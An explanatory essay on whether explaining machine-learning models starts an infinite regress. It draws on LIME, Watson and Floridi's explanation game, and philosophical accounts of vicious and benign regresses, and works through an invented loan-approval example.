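# Infinite regress in explaining machine-learning models: can explanations be explained without end?

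## What is an infinite regress, and why might explaining a model start one?

People who rely on machine-learning models often want to know why a model gave the answer it did. Many of the tools researchers have built to explain models work by building a second, simpler model of the first. If a model needs explaining, and the explanation is itself a model, then the explanation may need explaining too, and so may whatever explains it. Philosophers have long worried about endless series of this kind, which they call infinite regresses. Whether explaining a model starts one, and whether it would do any harm, depends on what repeats at each step.

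### Trained models and explanations of them

A trained model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. The input might be a patient's record or a photograph, stored as a list of numbers, and the output might be the probability that the patient has flu. A training procedure produces the function, rather than a person writing it by hand. The procedure starts from a general form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changes them until the outputs fit a set of examples. The target model, written $f$, is the model whose outputs someone wants explained.

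People call a model a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. Sometimes the owner keeps the model secret, but more often the model is too large to follow. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, and a thousand trees are too many to hold in mind even if each one is small enough to read. A neural network may have billions of parameters, hardly any of which means much by itself. Printing them all out would describe the model completely but would not help a reader understand it.

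A post hoc explanation is made after training and does not change the target model. One widely used method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that the method only has to run $f$ and needs no access to its internals. "Local" means that it explains one output at a time. The idea is that a function too complicated to describe as a whole may still be simple near a single point, as a winding road looks straight over a few metres.

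LIME first redescribes the case in terms a person can read, using the words in a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in a photograph. It treats each word or patch as a switch that is on or off. It then makes thousands of altered copies of the case by switching off random selections of words or patches, runs $f$ on every copy and records the output. It gives less weight to copies further from the original. Finally, it fits a linear model to the weighted results, which multiplies each switch's value by a number and adds up the products. The linear model is "sparse", meaning it may use only a few of the switches. The explanation consists of those switches and their numbers.

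In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation model $g$ that gives the smallest value of the sum

$$\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x), \qquad g \in G,$$

where $x$ is the case to explain, $G$ is the family of simple models on offer, $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ in the neighbourhood of $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

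Here $z'$ is the list of switches for one altered copy, $z$ is the same copy in the form that $f$ accepts, $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. In the sparse linear version, the penalty is zero for up to $K$ features and infinite for more. An exact solution would take too long to compute, so Ribeiro and colleagues first pick $K$ features using Lasso, a standard selection method, and then fit their weights by least squares.

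Their illustration is a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that $f$ gives a probability of 0.80 for the patient as recorded, 0.45 with the sneeze switched off, 0.60 with the headache switched off, and 0.90 with "no fatigue" switched off. A linear model with a constant term reproduces all four results if it gives the sneeze a weight of +0.35, the headache +0.20 and "no fatigue" −0.10. If sneeze and headache are switched off together, the linear model subtracts both weights and predicts 0.25, but $f$ might return 0.40, because in $f$ each symptom counts for more when the other is present. No linear model can match all five results, so any fit has some error, and the distance weights push most of it onto the copies that least resemble the real patient.

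The fidelity of an explanation is how closely the outputs of $g$ match those of $f$. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that complete fidelity is often impossible unless the explanation is a complete description of the model. This matters for the regress because an explanation short enough to read will usually be a different function from the one it explains, with outputs of its own.

It can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on newly collected web pages about the same two subjects.

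In another experiment they deliberately built a bad classifier of wolves and huskies, training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and asked whether they trusted it. Ten did. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which marked the patches that led to each prediction, only three did. The number who named snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look, but that alone probably doesn't explain a rise to 25 out of 27.

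### Harmless and vicious regresses

Ross Cameron, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, defines an infinite regress as a series of related elements with "a first member but no last member", in which each element leads to the next. An infinite regress argument appeals to such a series, usually to attack the theory that produces it. The critic applies one of the theory's principles and shows that the result requires applying it again.

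Showing that a theory produces an infinite regress does not by itself refute the theory. The standard axioms of arithmetic produce one. Under these axioms, every natural number has a successor, zero is not the successor of any number, and no two numbers share a successor, so each number requires a new one. Few people consider this an objection to arithmetic, because there was no reason to expect the numbers to run out.

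In *Infinite Barbarians*, Daniel Nolan calls a regress vicious if its presence makes a theory undesirable or unacceptable, and benign, or harmless, if it doesn't. His example of a vicious regress comes from a crude theory of vision, in which a person sees because a tiny man, a homunculus, sits in the eye, looks out and reports to the brain. But the homunculus also has to see, so it needs a smaller homunculus in its own eye, and so on. However far the series goes, it never explains what seeing is.

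The theory of vision fails at its first step because it uses sight to explain sight. The endless series only makes this fault obvious. The philosopher John Passmore thought that philosophical regresses in general reveal when an explanation has the same form as the thing it was meant to explain. Ricki Bliss has more recently defended a similar account, though she does not extend it to every vicious regress.

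Nolan answers with a case from Roman history. Historians explain the Sarmatians' crossing of the Danube into the Empire by pressure from the Goths, and later movements of the Goths by pressure from the Huns. These are respectable explanations, but it would be absurd to continue them to infinity, because the Eurasian plain and its population were finite. That absurdity gives nobody a reason to doubt that the Goths pushed the Sarmatians. The example seems to refute the idea that a vicious regress always discredits its first step. It also fits the wider thesis of *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?* (Nolan, 2001) that regresses can be vicious for several different reasons, and that some are vicious only because accepting the theory means believing in more things than we need.

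Anyone who objects that explanations of models never end must therefore also say what is wrong with the series. The first explanation may fail, as the homunculus does. Or it may be fine, and only the infinite continuation is impossible or extravagant, in which case the person who received the first explanation still has a good one.

The verdict may also depend on what one wanted to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with a bag of sugar. Anne has none and borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Anne gains a bag, yet nobody in the line loses one. Bliss argues, about a parallel series in metaphysics, that each member is explained by the next, but nothing explains why there is anything to pass along at all. In the same way, "from Breanna" is enough to explain how Anne got her sugar, but the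 series doesn't explain why there is any sugar in the line.

One person must have sugar before another can get it from them. The same entry reports Bob Hale's distinction between explanations that are transmissive in this way and those that are not. In a transmissive explanation, the second item must have the feature to give it to the first. In a non-transmissive one, the second item may also have the feature, but that plays no part in the explanation. An endless series of explanations looks suspicious for the same reason the sugar does if they are transmissive, but need not otherwise.

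### Why an explanation need not be explained first

Children discover that they can answer any explanation with another "why?". The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, calls this the why-regress and considers it harmless. His example is the moon, which always turns the same side to the earth because it spins once on its axis in the time it takes to go once round the earth. One can then ask why the two periods are equal, which is an excellent but separate question. Someone who cannot answer it has still learned something about the moon from the first explanation.

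A critic who calls the why-regress vicious must also assume that only something already explained can explain anything else. Understanding would then be like the sugar, in that an explanation would have to have it before passing it on. Lipton rejects this assumption and says that understanding is not a substance that travels from the explanation to the thing explained. He then uses the why-regress to test theories of understanding. The theory that explaining means reducing the strange to the familiar has difficulty with the test if it implies that only what we already understand can explain. The theory that explaining something means giving information about its causes passes, because we can know that C caused E without knowing what caused C. Lipton prefers the causal theory, but admits that philosophers have no adequate account of causation and that some good explanations, for example in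 mathematics, cite no causes.

He does not argue at length that the answer about the moon really explains. He takes it as a fact about how people explain things. An opponent could deny this and say that an unexplained explanation gives no understanding. But everyone eventually reaches an explanation they can't explain, so it would follow that nobody has ever understood anything.

The wolves and huskies show the same pattern in a trained model. If we ask why the classifier labelled this husky a wolf, the answer is the snow. If we ask why snow counts towards "wolf", the answer is that every wolf in the training photographs stood in front of it. If we ask why again, the answer is that the researchers chose the photographs that way. The students got the first answer from LIME, and many of them stopped trusting the classifier because of it. They could see without the second answer that a classifier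 that relies on snow will fail on a husky in winter.

### Three regresses that sound alike

One can ask "And what explains that?" about any explanation of a model. The question can start at least three different regresses, depending on what "that" refers to, and a discussion can easily shift from one to another.

The why-regress concerns what an explanation cites.

1. Every explanation of an output cites something, such as a feature of the input or a fact about the training data.
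2. Whatever an explanation cites, someone can ask why it is so.
3. Any answer to that question is a further explanation, which cites something in its turn.

In the new-model regress, explaining a model produces a new model, which could itself need explaining. David Watson and Luciano Floridi raised this regress in 2020, treating the explainer and the person who learns from the explanation as together forming the new model.

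1. When someone explains a model and a recipient learns from the explanation, the two together form a function from inputs to predicted outputs.
2. Someone else can ask to have any such function explained.
3. Explaining it to that person produces another function of the same kind.

The trust regress concerns the grounds for believing an explanation. This is the regress at issue when Durán and Jongsma (2021) ask whether interpretable stand-ins can make medical AI trustworthy in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*

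1. Nobody should believe an explanation without first having grounds to trust the explainer that produced it.
2. Only a further explanation, of how that explainer works, can supply those grounds.
3. The further explanation comes from an explainer too, so the first premise applies to it as well.

The wolf classifier can start all three regresses. A student who learns from LIME that the snow produced the answer "wolf" may ask why snow has this effect, which starts the why-regress. The student can now also predict the classifier's answer for a new photograph. If a friend asks why the student predicts "wolf" for one photograph and "husky" for another, the new-model regress starts, because the friend is asking about the student's predictions, which may differ from the classifier's. A student may also reasonably ask whether LIME marked the right patches, since LIME works from random samples, and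 *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that this sampling is one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. If the only acceptable answer is a second tool that explains LIME, the trust regress starts.

The series also run in different directions. The why-regress goes deeper into one target model and its history. The new-model regress moves away from the target model, because each new function is built on an explanation of the one before, and learning about the original means tracing the whole series back. In the trust regress, no one may believe the first explanation until the second is in place, or the second until the third is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the direction of dependence matters to some philosophers. Those who object to a series in which each item depends on the next tend not to object when each item depends on the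 one before, since such a series has a starting point that depends on nothing later.

For the same reason, Lipton's answer to the why-regress does not solve the trust regress. A student can understand the classifier's mistake through the snow without knowing why snow matters to the classifier. But if the student has no reason to think that LIME found the right patches, LIME gives them no reason to think that snow contributed to the mistake. Lipton himself separates understanding from grounds for belief, and notes that in one sense of "reason", one claim gives a reason to believe another only if there is a reason to believe the first. Peter Klein, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes, holds instead that one proposition can be a reason for another simply by making it more probable. He thinks there must still be a reason for the supporting proposition, but that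 this further reason is not part of what makes the support good.

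## How does an explanation become a new model that can be explained?

The new-model regress depends on the claim that people who receive an explanation come away with a model of their own. Watson and Floridi's *The Explanation Game* makes this claim precise by describing an idealised procedure. Alice wants to know why a target model $f$ gave a particular output. Bob, who can run $f$ on any input, tries to teach her to predict what $f$ would do in similar cases.

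As an example, a made-up loan model approves a loan if the applicant's income is over 40 and their debt is under 10, or if their savings are over 100, with all amounts in thousands of pounds. Alice earns 35, owes 5 and has savings of 20, so the bank turns her down. This rule is simple, but a real credit model might combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can follow. The example therefore assumes that neither Alice nor Bob can see the rule, and that Bob can only submit applications and see the decisions.

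### What Alice has to specify

Alice first names the outcome she expected or wanted instead. Watson and Floridi illustrate this with a model that reads handwritten digits and mistakes a 1 for a 7. Bob could point out that the digit has no closed loops, which would explain why the model did not answer 8 or 9, but Alice wanted to know why it did not answer 1. In the loan case, she wants to know why the bank refused her rather than approving her.

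She also states a level of abstraction, meaning the terms in which she wants the answer. Someone asking about a handwritten digit probably wants to hear about curves and edges rather than single pixels. Alice wants to hear about her income, debts and savings.

Finally, Alice needs some idea of why she is asking. The game represents this with a list of her choices, a list of hypotheses, a probability for each hypothesis, and a utility for each pairing of a choice with a hypothesis. A utility is a number for how good or bad the result would be for her. Alice is deciding whether to take on extra work and apply again. Her two hypotheses are that a few thousand more in income would have got her the loan, and that it would not have. She thinks they are equally likely before she hears from Bob.

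This is a lot to expect of someone who has just been refused a loan. Watson and Floridi reply that idealisations have been useful in other sciences, as frictionless planes have in physics, and that people who ask for an explanation often already have an alternative outcome and a choice in mind. They add that either "Alice" or "Bob" could be a group of people working with software rather than an individual. This will matter when someone asks for an explanation of Alice.

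### How Bob's model and Alice's model take shape

Bob starts by translating. He has data on $f$, consisting of inputs paired with the outputs $f$ gives for them, and he needs a map $\psi$ (the Greek letter psi) that rewrites these data in Alice's terms. For the handwritten digit he might turn ten possible answers into two, "1" and "not 1", and group the pixels into larger patches. Alice's debt and savings are both low, and she is not planning to change either, so Bob decides that only income needs to vary. His map takes an application with three numbers and keeps one:

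$$\psi(\text{income}, \text{debt}, \text{savings}) = \text{income}.$$

Sometimes Alice will ask about a variable that $f$ doesn't take as input. Watson and Floridi give the example of a model that uses an applicant's postcode, which often predicts race, but not race itself. Changing only the applicant's race cannot change the output. To find out whether race matters indirectly, Bob has to collect outside data and train a further model of how postcode and race are related. Any errors in that model carry over into his explanation.

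Once the map is settled, Bob invents applicants who resemble Alice, runs $f$ on each, translates the results and fits an explanation model $g$ to them. He can choose $g$ from any family of models that Alice could follow, such as short lists of if–then rules. LIME is the special case of this game in which Bob uses only sparse linear models. For the loan, he gets a one-condition rule that approves applicants whose income is over 40.

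Alice then puts what-if questions to $g$. In symbols, a question has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y' \mid do(X'_j = x')\bigr] = \;?$$

where $X'_j$ is one of the translated inputs, $x'$ is the value Alice gives it, $Y'$ is the translated output and $\mathbb{E}$ means its expected value. The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation. It means that Alice sets the input to a value, rather than looking up people who happen to have that value. People who earn 60 may also tend to have large savings, so their approval rate would not tell her what more income alone would do. Bob gives her the answer from $g$, along with a figure for how often $g$ is wrong about $f$. From many such answers Alice builds a model $h$, which predicts what $g$ would return.

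In ordinary conversation, Bob would tell Alice "income over 40", and she might later remember it as "over about 45". In the formal game, she learns from the answers to her questions, and she can arrive at 45 even with a perfect memory. Suppose she asks about incomes of 40 and 50 and hears "refuse" and "approve". Any limit from 40 up to just under 50 fits both answers, so 45 is a reasonable guess. Asking about an income of 44 would show her that the limit is lower.

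The table compares the three models on Alice and four other invented applicants.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Savings | Bank's $f$ | Bob's $g$ | Alice's $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 35 | 5 | 20 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Ravi | 42 | 5 | 20 | approve | approve | refuse |
| Cara | 50 | 5 | 20 | approve | approve | approve |
| Dan | 50 | 15 | 20 | refuse | approve | approve |
| Ella | 30 | 5 | 120 | approve | refuse | refuse |

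### Accuracy, simplicity and relevance

The game scores an explanation in three ways. Accuracy depends on the error of $g$ against $f$, averaged over $n$ test cases:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(g, Z_f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\bigl(g(x'_i),\, f(x_i)\bigr), \qquad x'_i = \psi(x_i).$$

$Z_f$ is the data on $f$, and $L$ is a loss function, which sets how much each mistake counts. If $L$ is 1 when $f$ and $g$ disagree and 0 when they agree, the score is the share of cases that $g$ gets wrong. In the table, $g$ is wrong about Dan and Ella, so the score is 0.4. But Dan has much more debt than Alice, and Ella has much larger savings, so the error falls if Bob gives more weight to applicants who resemble Alice. The error is zero if he counts only Alice, Ravi and Cara.

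Simplicity depends on the error of Alice's model against Bob's:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(h, Z_g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\bigl(h(x'_i),\, g(x'_i)\bigr).$$

Here $h$ differs from $g$ only on Ravi, so the score is 0.2. The game never scores $h$ against $f$ directly. In the table, $h$ and $f$ disagree about three of the five applicants, because Alice has inherited both of Bob's mistakes and added one of her own.

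Watson and Floridi measure the simplicity of one model by the errors of another because they doubt that anything can be simple independently of who has to understand it. In one of their examples, Bob explains a neural network by writing out its whole formula. His explanation has no error, but Alice can't use it to predict anything without running the network again.

Relevance depends on what Alice can do with the explanation. After hearing it she revises the probabilities of her hypotheses, works out the expected utility of each choice and takes the best:

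$$\max_{a \in A} \; \sum_{c \in C} P(c \mid E)\, u(a, c),$$

where $A$ is her list of choices, $C$ her list of hypotheses, $u$ her utilities and $E$ everything she has learned from $g$ and $h$. Two explanations can be equally accurate and equally simple while only one is of any use to her. Bob could have told Alice that her savings were not over 100. That is true, and larger savings would indeed have got her the loan, but she can earn another 6 by taking on extra work, whereas saving another 80 might take her decades.

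In Watson and Floridi's numerical example of such a case, a bank lends to anyone who is white or wealthy, although the law forbids it to consider race. It refuses a poor black applicant and tells her that her finances were the reason. Suing is worth 5 to her if race was the cause and −1 if wealth was, and not suing is worth 0 either way. If the bank's explanation leads her to give wealth a probability of 0.9, suing is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4, so she doesn't sue. If she is instead told that race was the reason and gives race a probability of 0.9, suing is worth 4.4. The two explanations are equally simple, and if all four combinations of race and wealth are equally common, they are also equally accurate, since each is wrong about a quarter of applicants.

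The example shows why relevance needs its own score, but also shows a weakness in that score. Before she heard anything, the applicant gave each hypothesis a probability of one half, which made suing worth 2. The bank's true statement therefore left her worse off than if the bank had said nothing. This happened because the calculation treats race and wealth as rival hypotheses, although under this bank's rule a change in either would have got her the loan. The score also depends on what Alice believes after the explanation, so an explanation that gave her false hope could score well.

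Alice can set a limit for each score and count an explanation as satisfactory if it falls within all three limits. Often she will have to trade one score against another. Suppose that on a larger sample the bank's full rule makes no errors, but Alice mispredicts it 20% of the time. "Income over 40" is wrong about 10% of applicants and "income over 50" is wrong about 18%, and she mispredicts each of them 4% of the time. If all three explanations are equally relevant, she can discard "income over 50", because "income over 40" is more accurate and no worse on the other scores. The remaining two form the Pareto frontier, the set of explanations that can't be improved on one score without making another worse. The frontier may contain no satisfactory explanation. If Alice wanted both error rates below 5%, neither explanation would qualify, and she would have to relax a limit or start a new round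 with different terms.

### When the game is guaranteed to work

Watson and Floridi state three conditions under which the players will, with probability one, reach the Pareto frontier.

The first is that the families from which Bob and Alice choose their models have finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that a family can label in every possible way. For example, the family of rules "approve if income is over $t$", for any number $t$, has VC dimension 1. It can approve or refuse any single applicant, depending on $t$, but it cannot produce all four labellings of two applicants, because it cannot approve someone who earns 30 while refusing someone who earns 50. A family that could fit any labels on any number of cases would fit every sample perfectly, so a perfect fit would be no evidence of accuracy on new cases. When the dimension is finite,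 the error measured on a sample approaches the true error as the sample grows, so the players can rely on their scores for accuracy and simplicity.

They also need every what-if question to have a single answer that the available data can determine. Bob can easily answer questions about the model's own inputs by running $f$, but he has to say what he is holding fixed, because the answer to "What if I earned 42?" is different for someone who owes 5 than for someone who owes 15. The data may not determine the answers to questions about things outside the model, such as race in the postcode example, because several causal explanations can fit the same data.

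Lastly, Alice must be rational, meaning that her preferences are consistent and she uses Bayes's theorem to update her probabilities on new evidence. Otherwise there may be no best choice for the relevance score to measure.

If each step also runs in a reasonable time, so does the whole round, but finding a good map will probably take longer. Trying every subset of the inputs means checking $2^d$ subsets for a model with $d$ inputs. That is 8 for the loan model, but more than $10^{30}$ for a model with 100 inputs, so Bob needs some idea of what Alice cares about before he starts.

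Even if Alice and Bob play the game perfectly, these conditions don't require her model to match the bank's model, $f$. Further questions would soon correct her mistake about Ravi by moving her limit from 45 towards 40. But no number of questions about income will correct her mistake about Ella, because Bob's map discards savings.

### The team as a new function

Watson and Floridi answered four objections to their theory in a preprint posted in December 2019, and added the regress objection before the article appeared in 2020. They see no danger of a regress for any one Alice and Bob, whose round ends once they have the scores, but the worry arises when other people join in.

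Alice and Bob can together take any loan application and return a prediction. Bob's map translates the application, and Alice's model gives the answer:

$$f_2(x) = h(\psi(x)).$$

This is the team function. In the example, it approves applications with an income over 45 and refuses the rest. A second inquirer, Alice2, can ask why $f_2$ gave some output, and a second helper, Bob2, can query $f_2$ just as Bob queried $f$.

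Ravi earns 42, owes 5 and has savings of 20. The bank's model approves him, but Alice predicts a refusal. Alice2, a friend of Ravi's, has heard this prediction and wants to know the reason. Bob2 tests applications on the team. An income of 44 gives a refusal and 46 gives an approval, while changes to debt and savings make no difference. He tells Alice2 that Ravi gets a refusal because his income is below 45. This correctly explains $f_2$, but it is wrong about $f$, which approves Ravi and has its limit at 40. Bob2 could also correctly say that debt does not affect $f_2$. An applicant who thought this was true of the bank's model might borrow another 10 before applying.

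Watson and Floridi take their minimum standard for an explanation from the philosopher James Woodward. The explanation's general claims must be at least roughly accurate, and it must give the right output both for the actual input and for some change to the input that would have altered the output. "Income below 45" meets this standard for $f_2$ and Ravi, since $f_2$ refuses him at 42 and would approve him at 46. It fails for $f$ and Ravi, because $f$ did not refuse him. If we allow 45 as roughly accurate, the rule also meets the standard for $f$ and Alice, whom the bank refused at 35 and would have approved at 50. So if Alice checks her rule only against her own case and a large rise in income, she will find nothing wrong with it.

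The construction repeats. Bob2 has a map $\psi_2$ and an explanation model $g_2$, and Alice2 ends up with a model $h_2$. Together they form $f_3(x) = h_2(\psi_2(x))$, which a third pair can investigate, and in general

$$f_{k+1}(x) = h_k(\psi_k(x)), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$$

where $f_1$ is the original $f$, and $\psi_1$ and $h_1$ are the first pair's map and model. Nothing in the definition makes the series stop. Watson and Floridi accept this but deny that it does harm, on the grounds that each game ends properly for its own Alice and that later teams can be expected to stray from the original.

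Bob's model $g$ does not appear in the formula for $f_2$. Alice learned from $g$, but the team then predicts using only the map and $h$. In the loan example, the map just picks out the income, which Alice can read off an application herself, so the "team" is really Alice alone. For a photograph, she might need Bob's software to divide the picture into patches before she could predict anything, and the two would then be more of a team.

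By the same formula, the regress would produce nothing new if $g$ matched $f$ on every input and $h$ matched $g$. Then $f_2$ would be $f$, and Alice2 would be asking about the bank's model. A new function arises only if the explanation is imperfect or its recipient understands it imperfectly.

### Does the recipient really have a separate model?

Watson and Floridi set out the regress in a few sentences and do not examine its premises. The tests below are this report's analysis of their argument, and Watson and Floridi might not accept all of it.

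The construction assumes that Alice comes away with something that yields predictions, and many psychologists would agree. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) builds on the idea of a mental model, which lets a person both understand and predict a thing, and counts an explanation of an AI system as good if it fits the recipient's mental model well. The argument also requires Alice's model to differ from Bob's. *GFGE* (2026) gives a general reason why it might. The explainer and the listener each interpret what is in front of them through their own framework, so the listener may take away something the explainer did not mean.

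There is experimental evidence too. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) gave 200 people in the UK explanations of simple models that sort patients into high and low risk of a chronic disease, using up to seven measurements such as glucose and body-mass index (BMI). Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself, a bar chart of how much each measurement matters overall, a plot of how one patient's result changes as two measurements vary, and a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter a patient's result. For each explanation, participants judged two statements, one that the explanation settled and one that it left open, as true, false or impossible to infer.

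People did better on the statements that the explanation settled. The bar chart and the plot were the easiest to understand, but they also led more people to draw unsupported conclusions. For instance, the bar chart shows how much BMI and insulin matter, but not whether higher values would raise a patient's predicted risk. Participants who drew unsupported conclusions were also more confident than those who saw that the explanation did not go that far.

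Xuan and colleagues chose models simple enough that every explanation was exactly faithful, so the participants' mistakes cannot have come from Bob's side. The explanation also stayed on the screen while people answered, so forgetting can't account for the mistakes. In the terms of the game, $h$ went beyond $g$ even when $g$ was exactly faithful and visible. The study did not ask people to predict results for a series of new patients, so it does not provide a simplicity score. Some participants may also have been reluctant to answer "cannot infer", which was always the right answer for the open statements.

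*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes adding a second explanation that addresses whatever the recipient is likely to infer wrongly from the first. For example, Bob might tell Alice that "income over 40" applies to people with little debt and does not cover people with large savings. That would bring her model closer to the bank's, but she would still have a model.

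### Is the team a supervised learner?

Watson and Floridi describe the team as a new supervised learning algorithm, but by their own definitions this conflates an algorithm with a function. The algorithm is the training procedure, which learns from examples with known answers, and the function is what the training produces. Alice and Bob behave like an algorithm while they play the game, and $f_2$ is the function they produce.

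With that correction, the description fits the idealised players well. Bob learns from applications that $f$ has labelled "approve" or "refuse", and Alice learns from incomes that $g$ has labelled. Both choose from a fixed family of models and try to make as few mistakes as possible. A real Alice may instead pick up a rule of thumb from one remark and never test it.

The regress does not need this premise, though. Alice2 only needs Alice's predictions to depend on the applications in some stable way, however that dependence came about. If Alice had got "over 45" from a rumour, Alice2 could explain her predictions just as well.

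People often wouldn't need Bob2's help with a rule as short as "income over 45", since Alice could just state it. But Watson and Floridi's game defines simplicity relative to a particular recipient. A doctor might understand a diagnostic model through an explanation in terms of enzyme levels, and predict its outputs well, while the patient finds the doctor's predictions as baffling as the model's. If simplicity were the same for everyone, a chain of explanations could end for all inquirers at the first simple model. Because it is relative, each new person may find the last person's understanding opaque.

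### Does Alice's model reach beyond her own case?

Bob promised Alice only that she could predict the bank's model in cases like hers. Her model gives an answer for any income, and Bob's map accepts any application, so $f_2$ returns an output for Ella as well as for Ravi. But nobody has checked whether the output for Ella is accurate. Bob fitted $g$ to applicants with small savings, and if he weights the scores by closeness to Alice, a mistake about Ella hardly affects them.

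A careful Alice would decline to predict Ella's result. Then $f_2$ would be defined only for applicants who resemble Alice, and Bob2 could explain it only for them. If he asked about someone at the edge of that range, some of the altered cases he wanted to try would fall outside it and get no answer. The chain can still continue within the range. Ravi has the same debt and savings as Alice and earns only 7 more, so he falls well inside it, and the bank's model and Alice's still give different results for him.

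People are often less careful than this. Xuan and colleagues found that participants drew general conclusions about a model from explanations of a single case, and conclusions about a single case from general explanations. A real Alice may well apply "income over 45" to everyone she knows, including people with large savings. Her $f_2$ then covers all applicants, and it is least reliable for the kinds of applicants that neither she nor Bob has examined.

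Bob could instead try to extend Alice's model deliberately. *Incremental XAI* (2024) describes a method that first gives people a simple linear explanation covering most cases, then adds a correction for the outliers. For the loan, Bob would begin with income and later add that savings over 100 are enough on their own. Explaining every case separately would give Alice far more to learn, because each case would have its own set of numbers.

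### Is the new function as easy to explain as the old one?

Watson and Floridi think that trained models, even complicated ones, are in some ways easier to explain than nature or society because they tend to have three properties. A trained model is complete, meaning that only its inputs affect its output. It is precise, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. It is also forthcoming, meaning that it answers any properly formed input, usually quickly and with few resources.

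Suppose Alice writes "approve if income is over 45" on a card and makes every prediction from the card. Her model is now frozen, and $f_2$ has all three properties. Only the application affects the answer, the same application always gets the same answer, and anyone with the card can work out as many answers as they like. Software with fixed settings could take Alice's place. Bob2 is then in at least as good a position as Bob was, since he can read the card.

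Without the card, $f_2$ may lack all three. Alice's prediction for Ravi might depend on whether she likes him or on something she read about the bank that morning, so the application alone no longer determines the output. She remembers the limit only as "about 45", so she might refuse an income of 45.5 on Monday and approve it on Tuesday. She will also get tired long before Bob2 has asked the thousands of questions that a method like LIME needs.

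Some of this is manageable. Watson and Floridi allow for models that answer by random sampling, and treat them as precise if the results settle down over many draws. Bob2 could likewise ask Alice the same question several times and average her answers. If her limit varies between 43 and 47, she will still refuse Ravi's 42 every time, so her disagreement with the bank remains. Unlike the bank's model, Alice can also tell Bob2 what she thinks her rule is. He should treat her account with some caution because, as Watson and Floridi point out in answering a different objection, people are often poor judges of how they reach their own conclusions.

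Alice's continued learning is harder to allow for. Convergence is guaranteed only if every what-if question has one fixed answer, and each new team must meet this condition again. Bob's queries don't change the bank's model. But if Bob2 asks Alice about an income of 41, she may begin to doubt her rule and call the bank. If she then lowers her limit to 40, she no longer predicts that the bank will refuse Ravi, and her predictions no longer follow the function that Bob2 set out to explain.

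## What brings a chain of explanations to an end?

Watson and Floridi present the regress as a worry that, if explanations have to be finite, the explanation game might stop in the wrong place or not stop at all. They answer that each game ends, by construction, at the proper place for the Alice playing it, and that someone else can then ask about the result without committing a fallacy.

### Each link ends, but the chain need not

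Every game can end without the series of games ending, just as every year ends but there need not be a last year. The game about $f_1$ may finish in an afternoon, and so may every later game, while there is always a further function $f_{k+1}$ to ask about. Watson and Floridi's reply shows at most that each game ends, and they don't try to show that the series does.

The chain can stay open because nothing Alice has learned depends on what happens later. She uses Bob's model and her own to decide whether to take on extra work. Both models are finished before Alice2 arrives, so adding more teams would not make her explanation any worse. The homunculus regress is different because the first homunculus in the eye can't see until a smaller one has seen.

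The formula for $f_{k+1}$ allows another game but does not require one. A real chain grows only when someone has a reason to ask for another explanation, so it is finite at any given date. People late in the chain may learn little about the original model, but each new pair that meets the same three conditions is still guaranteed to reach its own best explanations.

All this assumes that "the proper place" means more than the place where Alice happened to stop. If she gave up out of boredom, her game would end but would not count as a success.

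### When has Alice heard enough?

Watson and Floridi's reply runs two kinds of ending together. A round of the game ends when the players have scored the two models and Alice has updated her expected utilities. This happens however bad the explanation is, just as an exam ends whether or not the candidate passes. An explanation is satisfactory only if its error, complexity and irrelevance all fall within limits that the players chose beforehand:

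$$R_{\text{emp}}(g, Z_f) \le \varepsilon_1, \qquad R_{\text{emp}}(h, Z_g) \le \varepsilon_2, \qquad -\max_{a \in A}\sum_{c \in C} P(c \mid E)\,u(a,c) \le \varepsilon_3.$$

The minus sign turns relevance into irrelevance, so that a lower number is better on all three scores.

Suppose Alice will tolerate an error of 12% in Bob's model and 5% in her own predictions of it. Taking on extra work and applying again has a utility of 6 for her if a few thousand more in income would get her the loan, and −2 if it would not. Doing nothing has a utility of 0. She wants a choice with an expected utility of at least 5, so $\varepsilon_3$ is −5. On the larger sample from the earlier example, "income over 40" was wrong about 10% of applicants, and she mispredicted it 4% of the time. If the explanation raises her probability for the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, the extra work has an expected utility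 of 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 2 = 5.2. The explanation is then within all three limits, so she can stop asking for further explanations.

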